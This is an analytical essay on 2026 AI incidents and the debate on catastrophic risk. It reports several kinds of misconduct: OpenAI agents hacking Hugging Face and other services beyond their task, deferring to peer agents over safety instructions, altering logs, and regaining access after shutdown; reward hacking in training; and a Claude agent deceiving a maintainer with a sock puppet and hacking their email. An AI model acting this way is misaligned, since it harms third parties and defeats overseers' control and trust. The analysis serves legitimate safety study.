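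In the transcripts that METR read, many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. One noted that hacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These transcripts make it hard to believe that the models "may not have even considered the work 'cheating'", as Fortune (2026) reported in July, when some observers thought the agents had not understood what they were doing. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

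More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. METR found at most six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried. Some agents refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first obeyed, although both were using a computer that agents had hacked.

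Pressure from other agents also influenced what agents did. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. People defer to colleagues in much the same way, but they usually know which colleagues have the authority to approve something.

OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a reward. In another, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded for a perfect match. Such behaviour became more common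 during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI also thinks that training agents to cooperate through an official tool taught them to look for unofficial ways to cooperate.

It is hard to say whether this was human error. OpenAI rewarded conduct it did not want, as it had with the boat-racing game in 2016, an example its report on the Hugging Face incident mentions. But its staff try to remove faulty exercises, and they say they cannot guarantee that every exercise in a very large training run has an honest solution. If no known method would have caught all the faults, OpenAI did not neglect an ordinary precaution, and calling this human error anyway would make the human-error claim trivial.

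The agents' attempts at concealment are more worrying than the cheating, but the evidence on them is mixed. In at least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7%, an agent had altered the record of some steps so that it misstated what the agent had done. METR found only small, obvious tests of this ability, aimed at the automated scorer, and very little reasoning about hiding from people. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors finally see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's altered transcripts. Both agree that the agents discussed these plans openly in their written reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have caught them.

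### Rival readings

Almost nobody thinks the incident was misuse. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had acted with "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). People disagree about whether to blame those who ran the test or the way companies now train AI.

Andrew Ng blamed the people using the model. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), a letter to his newsletter readers in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, he wrote that users of a closed model had "unintentionally launched a significant cyberattack". He compared AI to a hammer, which helps or harms depending more on how responsibly people use it than on how it is made. He therefore wanted less effort spent on making models safe and more on making sure people use them responsibly.

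The table of failures gives Ng's reading a good deal of support, but the hammer is a poor comparison because a hammer cannot look for another way to finish a job on its own. OpenAI's researchers had told the agents what they were allowed to attack, but the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI's training of the model also mattered, because it had rewarded persistence and, by accident, cheating. Ng wrote before METR and OpenAI had published their findings, when it was still natural to think of the attacker as a single tool that somebody had misdirected.

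Ng's better argument was about defence, and concluded from Hugging Face's response to the break-in that open models make everyone safer. Hugging Face had first asked leading commercial models to analyse records of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, that defenders should have a capable model ready before an attack, and specifically said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

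In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, agents that worked for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. Yet OpenAI also describes agents building message boards and reaching the internet during ordinary training in May, and cheating more as training went on. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. The behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face was therefore not rare, though the attack itself may have been. In its shorter account, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that today's models could cause loss of control.

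The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave both explanations for the incidents. Its brief of 21 September, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, notes that no human directed the individual steps. In the press release, the panel called the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson". It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better sandboxes would not remove those tendencies, and a more capable agent might understand the sandbox well enough to plan around it.

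The panel's ranking makes sense for the long run, since companies know how to fix a shared login but not how to train an agent that never learns to cheat. But "goals of their own" may give the wrong impression, because most of the agents were still trying to get a good score on the test they had been set. A minority went further, and some of them wrote about helping the "collective" even where this could make them fail their own task, although several of these thought they had already spoiled their chances. The panel relied on the companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and earlier research, so it had no separate evidence. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

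Although all three of the panel's conditions for loss of control were present, people did stop the agents. The panel's definition of control, however, requires that people can stop them reliably. OpenAI could stop its agents at any time, and did so within a day or so of the alarm on 19 July, but it could not reliably notice that it needed to. Agents had been on the internet for 11 days by then, not counting the weeks before the server was replaced.

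### Unintended actions at Anthropic

Anthropic had problems similar to OpenAI's. It disclosed three intrusions of its own, and Reuters reported in December that agents from both companies had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

On 9 October Anthropic described a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. OpenAI had found the same tendency in its own agents, so it is unlikely to be the result of one faulty training run.

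In July one of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". OpenAI also took nearly two months to begin stopping its agents after one of its teams first saw the message board. Both companies were selling software that works in seconds, but they were far slower to check their own use of it.

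The false tip fits the human-error claim much better than the attack on Hugging Face does. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and cheapest type of model, and this version was already nine months old. Writing a believable tip takes little skill, and GPT-4 could have done it in 2023 if somebody had connected it to a web browser. The harm depended mainly on Anthropic's decision to let the model use live websites. An ordinary precaution was available, and Anthropic has since taken it by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A more capable model would not necessarily have made this mistake worse, and might even have been less likely to make it.

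### How much harm the incidents did

Nobody was hurt. At Hugging Face, agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained some private data and copied part of it to public pages. They also changed a private copy of the company's code, but nobody merged the change into the product. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets its users download. The company had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

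That last finding matters because many companies build products from models on Hugging Face, and an attacker who secretly altered a popular one could have harmed people far beyond Hugging Face itself. The agents had no reason to do this, since it would not have improved their scores. Elsewhere, they took over a customer's test program at the cloud company Modal and used four accounts on other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Anthropic called the impact of its incidents minimal, and a tip that the police website marks as spam takes up very little police time.

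None of this came near an existential catastrophe, or even OpenAI's much lower threshold for severe harm. The agents were pursuing a test score, which gave them no reason to hurt anyone. They broke into companies that store data and rent out computers, not ones that run power stations or make viruses. They also ran on OpenAI's own machines, and stopped when their computing budgets ran out or staff shut them down.

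The narrow aim was the least dependable of these protections, because OpenAI had not chosen it as a safeguard and the agents had already gone far beyond their assigned task. Shutting the agents down was not a lasting fix either. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to search for leftover accounts, disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and rebuild the compromised cluster. It then set out to shut down every model in the same family as the main attacker. It reported on 23 July that it had finished, but on 29 July staff found one more copy still running.

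## The warnings of autumn 2026 and the replies to them

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the AI industry on 8 September 2026, six weeks after OpenAI found another copy of its withdrawn research models still running. Coxon, then 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic hoping it would be more cautious. He now wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

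Coxon's complaint was mainly about competition. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand that pressure, though he did not call it fake. He pointed to researchers who saw the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. Dung had described much the same trap, in which individually reasonable decisions add up to reckless behavior by the group.

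Coxon also predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power, but his evidence was the progress he had seen at work, which outsiders could not check. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right and that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger's statement is more useful because he knows Anthropic's plans and had good reason to make them sound better.

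On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry needed to slow down. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Amodei warned that, without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. If nothing has happened by September 2027, it will be hard to tell whether he was wrong or the safeguards worked.

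An AI would not necessarily need superintelligence to take over much of the internet. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread to perhaps a tenth of the computers then online because he had misjudged how fast it would copy itself. Engineers removed it within days. AI agents that could find new security flaws and evade detection would be far harder to remove, and hospitals and power companies now depend on the internet. People could probably still recover from losing it temporarily, unless the agents used the computers for something worse.

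### Irving's four skills

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about even. He used this figure to express his view that experts had not settled the most basic disputes about AI, and did not claim to have calculated it. He expected experts to settle these disputes only when it was too late to change course, so he wanted developers to pause now.

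An unresolved dispute does not by itself justify even odds. A sceptic who is equally unsure could start from a much lower number, since most of the disasters people have feared from new technologies never happened. But Irving's practical conclusion would still hold at lower odds, as long as the risk is well above negligible and the evidence will arrive too late to act on.

*Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of Irving's essay, lists the four types of skill that he thinks an AI would need to kill everyone. He considers them very close to what companies deliberately train for. The table compares them with what AI agents had done by December.

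| Skill | What agents had done | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, to take over computers and move between them | Two OpenAI models broke into a hardened test network. | Nobody was defending the network. |
| Persuasion, to get people to act for the AI | A Claude agent invented a supporter to put pressure on a programmer. | It was trying to win one argument about one piece of code. |
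| Concealing its thoughts | Some of OpenAI's agents altered records of what they had done. | They discussed this openly in their written reasoning. |
| Planning and coordination between agents | About 1,200 agents used a message board, and hundreds joined one attack. | Some agents ignored or obstructed the others. |

So each skill existed in some form, but nobody had seen a system combine all four against people trying to stop it. The list also leaves out anything physical. To kill everyone, a system would need a virus, a weapon or some other means, and on Irving's account it would presumably get one by persuading or deceiving people, who would have to be competent. In the largest hands-on trial so far, AI models from 2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, so the system would need to recruit trained biologists or be a much better teacher than those models.

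### Christiano on high scores and weak brakes

Paul Christiano made the most detailed case. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method used in the 2019 project where a reversed sign made GPT-2 write obscenities. He, Amodei and Irving all worked on that project, so they know the method firsthand, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

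When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, Christiano wrote that reinforcement learning teaches models to get as much reward as possible. He developed the argument in November at the Hinton Lectures, three evenings in Toronto that Geoffrey Hinton hosted, and in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Training rewards a model for high scores, whether or not it has helped anyone.
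2. A model trained this way may pursue goals that go with reward but conflict with what people want. It would then have reasons to undermine human control, acquire resources and hide what it has done.
3. Models can tell when somebody is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so good results in tests are not very reassuring.
4. AI is doing more and more AI research, so systems could go from moderately powerful to superhuman in a few months.
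5. If a company then slowed down for safety, a rival state could steal its models or methods and continue.
6. Developers should therefore slow down now, until they have what they need to slow down safely later.

Christiano's example for the second step came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts that a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. The software's maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user and supported the request, and hacked the maintainer's email. Nobody had trained it to hate maintainers, but it had learned to finish tasks.

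That is good evidence that training for results can produce deception. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because such a system would try to seize power only if that looked like a promising way to get a high score. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued that this may not happen, because developers will mostly train models on tasks that last a week, or at most a month. In his view, that is too short for taking over the world to raise a model's score, so models will not learn to attempt it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that this was "a completely wrong argument".

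The incidents of the summer support Irving's view to some extent. OpenAI had accidentally rewarded its agents for cheating in short exercises, and they cheated on a larger scale when they had days to work. This shows that a habit learned on small tasks can carry over to bigger ones. But Shah's argument gives some reason to expect models to be better at short schemes than at those that require years of patience.

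Christiano also answered people who expect to notice a takeover and switch the machines off. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he told the audience a capable system could recruit human allies and play groups with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, people in the street might not know whether they were watching an AI problem or a government abusing its power. This makes the later checkpoints less reliable, because an off switch does not help much while the people who control it disagree about using it.

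Several of Christiano's premises concern human failings. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He thought fixing this would take months, possibly up to a year. In the meantime he wanted companies to stop improving their training methods, since better methods are easy to steal. He also doubted that companies could assess risks well enough to notice when things were going wrong. An advocate of the frailty argument could accept nearly all of this, but would disagree with Christiano about whether fixing the human failings is enough, because Christiano also thinks that no current method has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

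The speed of progress had changed his mind. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. In Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, he calls the previous three to six months "extremely alarming" to people following the field closely. Many sceptics had expected original research to remain beyond AI for much longer, so the results count against forecasts that rely on that expectation. Mathematics is still an odd way to judge danger, since a proof harms nobody and a computer can check it.

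Christiano admitted that few people shared his view that work on algorithms should stop. He described slowing down as "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models", rather than giving up the AI that people already use.

### What the sceptics replied

The longest exchange was between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, and Pinker declined because he thought such events were confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He instead published a list of reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed with him about debates but called his public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker (2026) answered in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, where he distinguished AI safety from AI doom.

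Pinker had explained that distinction at length in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In his view, intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and it does not bring a desire to dominate. He argued that people fear conquest by clever machines because the intelligence they know best evolved by natural selection in a competitive species. Engineers, in his account, develop technology step by step, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety. He therefore saw AI safety as ordinary engineering, and argued that doom would require people to be brilliant enough to build a superintelligence yet foolish enough to give it control without testing it.

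The first half of this argument is right about intelligence but does not answer Christiano's point that training supplies the goals. The Claude agent had no desire to dominate the maintainer and deceived them anyway. The second half is a claim about how engineers behave, so the events of 2026 are direct evidence about it. OpenAI restarted a test two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, which is close to the foolishness that Pinker thought implausible. It then changed its monitoring, sandboxes and rules, which is the step-by-step adjustment he described. Pinker's optimism depends on mistakes staying small enough to learn from, as they have so far.

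Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures the important issues. This criticism is fair, because the word suggests that the agents abandoned their instructions out of wickedness, when they were mostly doing what training had rewarded. It also directs attention away from the people who designed the training. Moody was still troubled by a case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board. They made an account whose name looked the same as the administrator's but contained one Cyrillic letter, a forgery that can deceive people whether or not the agents have anything like intentions.

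Other critics suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argued that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry attract investment. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry had imposed. Their suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful.

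However, Turing, Wiener and Good told versions of this story before there was an AI industry to promote, and Bostrom's book came out before OpenAI existed. Commercial motives also fit some of the speakers better than others. Amodei stood to gain from a large share sale, but Coxon had left the industry and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". The warnings may not help sales either, since Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development. Even when a speaker has a commercial motive, the claim still has to be checked against other evidence.

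Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, thought Christiano's place on OpenAI's board undermined his warning, and asked why researchers who believed such things would not be "ripping the wires out of the walls". But somebody who thinks a company is heading for disaster may reasonably join its board to change its course, and Christiano had written that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Still, Wilkins identified a real problem. If insiders lose credibility by staying and access to the evidence by leaving, the public has nobody well placed to tell it what is happening inside these companies.

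The mathematician Tim Gowers took neither side. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he did not know how worried to be. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had given up mathematical research immediately after winning the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Gowers reports the argument for helping: if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8.2 billion).

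The sum is correct, but it assumes that mathematicians can tell which work lowers the risk. Work on AI safety can also make AI more useful and so speed up its development, as RLHF did by making chatbots pleasant enough to sell. If an effort were as likely to raise the risk by 0.1% as to lower it by the same amount, the expected number of lives saved would be zero.

### The hardest simulated network

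The strongest new evidence on capability came on 1 December, when the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over its most difficult simulated company network. They did so without human help in every run they completed. Its builders had secured the network properly and planted no weaknesses in it, and both models did original security research to get through it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so 100 attempts would cost an attacker about $17,000.

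Three features of the test made it easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended, which may have spared them part of the break-in. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company's staff could notice an intruder, cut its connections and change the passwords. Hugging Face, for example, locked out OpenAI's agents in about two days.

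None of these explains the speed of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, never succeeded on this network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview was the only model that had completed an attack even on the institute's small, weakly defended network. Some sceptics thought in the spring that AI could break into only easy targets, and that view was out of date in less than eight months.

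The institute said its result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The inability argument has therefore failed for at least one kind of severe harm, and preventing that harm now depends on safeguards, defenders and the models' own behaviour.

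Severe harm is still far short of the end of civilisation. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that wiped computers around the world, including those of shipping companies, hospitals and a drug manufacturer. It caused perhaps $10 billion in damage, and the companies rebuilt their systems within weeks or months. An attack a hundred times as costly would be among the worst economic disasters in history, but people could still recover.

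To cause an existential catastrophe by hacking, an attacker would need to turn access to computers into lasting physical harm. They might cut off electricity across whole continents and prevent repairs until food supplies collapsed. They might steal the design of a dangerous virus, though somebody would still have to make it. Or they might make a nuclear power's warning screens show a false attack, deliberately repeating the alarm of November 1979. But officers check such warnings against radar and satellite data, so an intruder would also have to falsify that data, on military networks that are very different from a simulated company.

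An AI acting for itself would also need a reason to do any of this, and would have to keep running while people tried to stop it. The models in the December test attacked because the institute asked them to, so the result is better evidence about misuse than about loss of control. Capability, one of Bengio's three conditions, had grown since the summer, but the test did not measure the other two.

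### How much AI speeds up AI research

Christiano's fourth step depends on how much research AI can do by itself. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI looked at research tasks that staff had given its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 23% of them unaided in March and 46% in October. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

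With METR's formula for time horizons, one can turn these percentages into a growth rate. If a typical task takes three hours and *k* is 1, then:

*h* = 3 × P / (1 − P)

This gives a horizon of about 54 minutes in March and two hours and 33 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every 4.6 months. The value of *k* is a guess, and a smaller one would imply faster growth. The growth rate is nevertheless close to METR's, but the horizon is far below the working week that METR measured on its own tasks. OpenAI's figures therefore support both camps, because AI is much worse at real research than the best-known chart suggests but is improving about as fast.

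Google DeepMind gave a more sober account in October. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing power and investment.

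That last figure partly explains how AI can write most of the code without making much difference. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole job then goes 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast. That is only 1.14 times as fast when *s* is 12%, 1.85 times at 46%, and ten times at 90%. People also work faster when AI helps them, so these figures are not strict limits. But they show why a laboratory might see little effect for years and then a large one quite suddenly, as AI takes over the last parts of the job.

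By late November Google DeepMind's message had changed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview reported by The News International that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer models than the October study covered, or using the term loosely for any help from AI. The October finding deserves more weight because it rested on measurements, but it describes one company's past, and METR had found a clear acceleration at Anthropic in the same month.

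Patel asked Christiano a good sceptical question about METR's finding: if progress has doubled, why is revenue growth slowing? One explanation, from Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, is that customers take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, however quickly it improves. If that is right, slowing revenue growth is a sign of slow adoption and would not reassure anyone whose main fear is what happens inside the laboratories.

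### Pauses and proposed limits

Coxon thought that researchers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. OpenAI did briefly pause work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October it suspended all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the changes that followed. Training of these models now runs without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the barriers around them, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company must also review a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

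These pauses are evidence for Pinker's view that engineers respond to trouble, and they show that a leading company can stop without immediately losing its position. They also delayed progress only slightly. At METR's latest rate of growth, OpenAI lost about a tenth of a doubling during the 11 days in September. Christiano was asking for a pause of months, during which competitors could gain much more.

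A fast stop button also helps only if staff know when to press it, and in July OpenAI's staff did not. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies locked down their systems quickly after the summer but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

On 30 November Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a way out of the race. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Such an agreement would address Coxon's complaint, because a company that stopped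 at a limit would no longer hand the lead to a rival, provided that all the serious rivals had joined and nobody cheated.

It also needs a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss in the scaling laws, so the loss of 2.30 from the earlier example becomes a perplexity of about 10, and 1.60 becomes about 5. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is roughly as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely words. Developers can measure perplexity easily and precisely, but they have no such measure for "superintelligence".

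Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of those laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought the measure missed much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. The first objection is plainly right, because Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than people did. By this measure, AI passed human ability years before it could do most human work.

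Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Christiano fears this kind of training most because it rewards high scores. A badly chosen limit could therefore slow the growth of models' general knowledge while encouraging the methods through which OpenAI's agents learned to cheat.

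## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and of human-caused catastrophe

Anyone who says that human error will be the greater danger for decades is comparing two probabilities. Forecasters have often estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, but the well-known surveys have no separate question about human error. The closest substitutes are forecasts of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which are too broad because they include wars started and viruses released on purpose. AI forecasts are also too broad, because they include catastrophes that begin with human error, such as an engineer's carelessness.

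### The main estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He put the chance of one caused by AI with the wrong goals at one in ten, by engineered pandemics at about one in 30, and by nuclear war at one in 1,000. By his estimates, AI is nearly three times as likely to cause such a catastrophe as the other two combined. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus are more optimistic, but they also consider AI the largest risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three of those five percentage points.

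In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They questioned 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading venues, and worded the questions about extinction differently for different groups.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants: 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a contest run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Participants spent four months debating in teams and writing out their reasons. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers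 rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say. Rose Hadshar and the institute later published the results for AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers April and May 2026 and gives forecast dates for very capable AI, but no probability of extinction.

Two of the people who gave warnings that autumn also estimated the risk. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) reports that Coxon estimated a 10% chance of extinction within ten years if AI companies do not change course. Irving's estimate was about 50%, and he thought that what people do over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome.

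| Source | Respondents | Outcome | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals | 100 years | 10% |
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | The same from engineered pandemics | 100 years | 3.3% |
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | The same from nuclear war | 100 years | 0.1% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 149 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 15.7% |
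| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | The same | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | The same | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | To 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 forecasters in the superforecaster group | The same | To 2100 | Median 0.38% |
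| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts and superforecasters | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Assuming it happens before 2100 | Median year 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Coxon, September 2026 | One former AI researcher | Extinction, if companies do not change course | 10 years | 10% |
| Irving, October 2026 | One AI safety researcher | Smarter-than-human AI kills everyone | None given | About 50% |

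Evan Hubinger gave the figure of "over 10%" within a decade that many people attributed to Coxon, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains. Hubinger added that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself, according to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*. So he agrees with the sceptic about the risk today, but not about the risk in the coming decades.

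The tournament is especially useful because the same superforecasters judged AI and nuclear weapons with the same definitions and dates. These are their medians:

| Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons do so | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
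| Nuclear weapons do so | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

The superforecasters agreed with the sceptic about the lesser catastrophe, rating nuclear weapons as more dangerous than AI up to 2100. They agreed about extinction only in the short run, but thought AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause it by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100. The AI experts were far more worried and put the chance of the lesser AI catastrophe at 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100.

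When the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing the risk of catastrophe, both groups, including the superforecasters, gave the largest share to AI. After the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had to divide $50 billion as if nobody were already spending money on these risks.

### Why an average would mean little

These estimates can't be meaningfully averaged because they are for different things. Ord's existential catastrophe includes a permanent dictatorship, whereas extinction in the tournament meant that almost everyone died. Coxon's figure depends on what companies do. Dario Amodei's often-quoted 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could describe many different outcomes.

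The forecasts also cover different time spans, so two people who both say "10%" may disagree about the annual risk by a factor of ten. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year, while 10% over a hundred years is about 0.105% a year.

The result also depends on the type of average, and there is no neutral way to choose one. The ordinary mean of Irving's 50% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 25%. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 4.4%.

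Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event about extinction was asked a version of the AI researchers' question. Their median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the AI researchers' 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced between the two surveys, but people who attend such an event are also more likely to be worried about extinction. The survey of AI researchers may have a similar problem, because only 15% of those invited took part.

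Wording alone can change the answers. Grace and colleagues asked another 661 researchers how likely it was that human *inability to control* AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. This is only one way AI could cause either outcome, so its probability should be no higher than for AI in general. Yet the median was 10%, twice as high, probably because the question brought a vivid scenario to mind. In a related study that they cite, college graduates' answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

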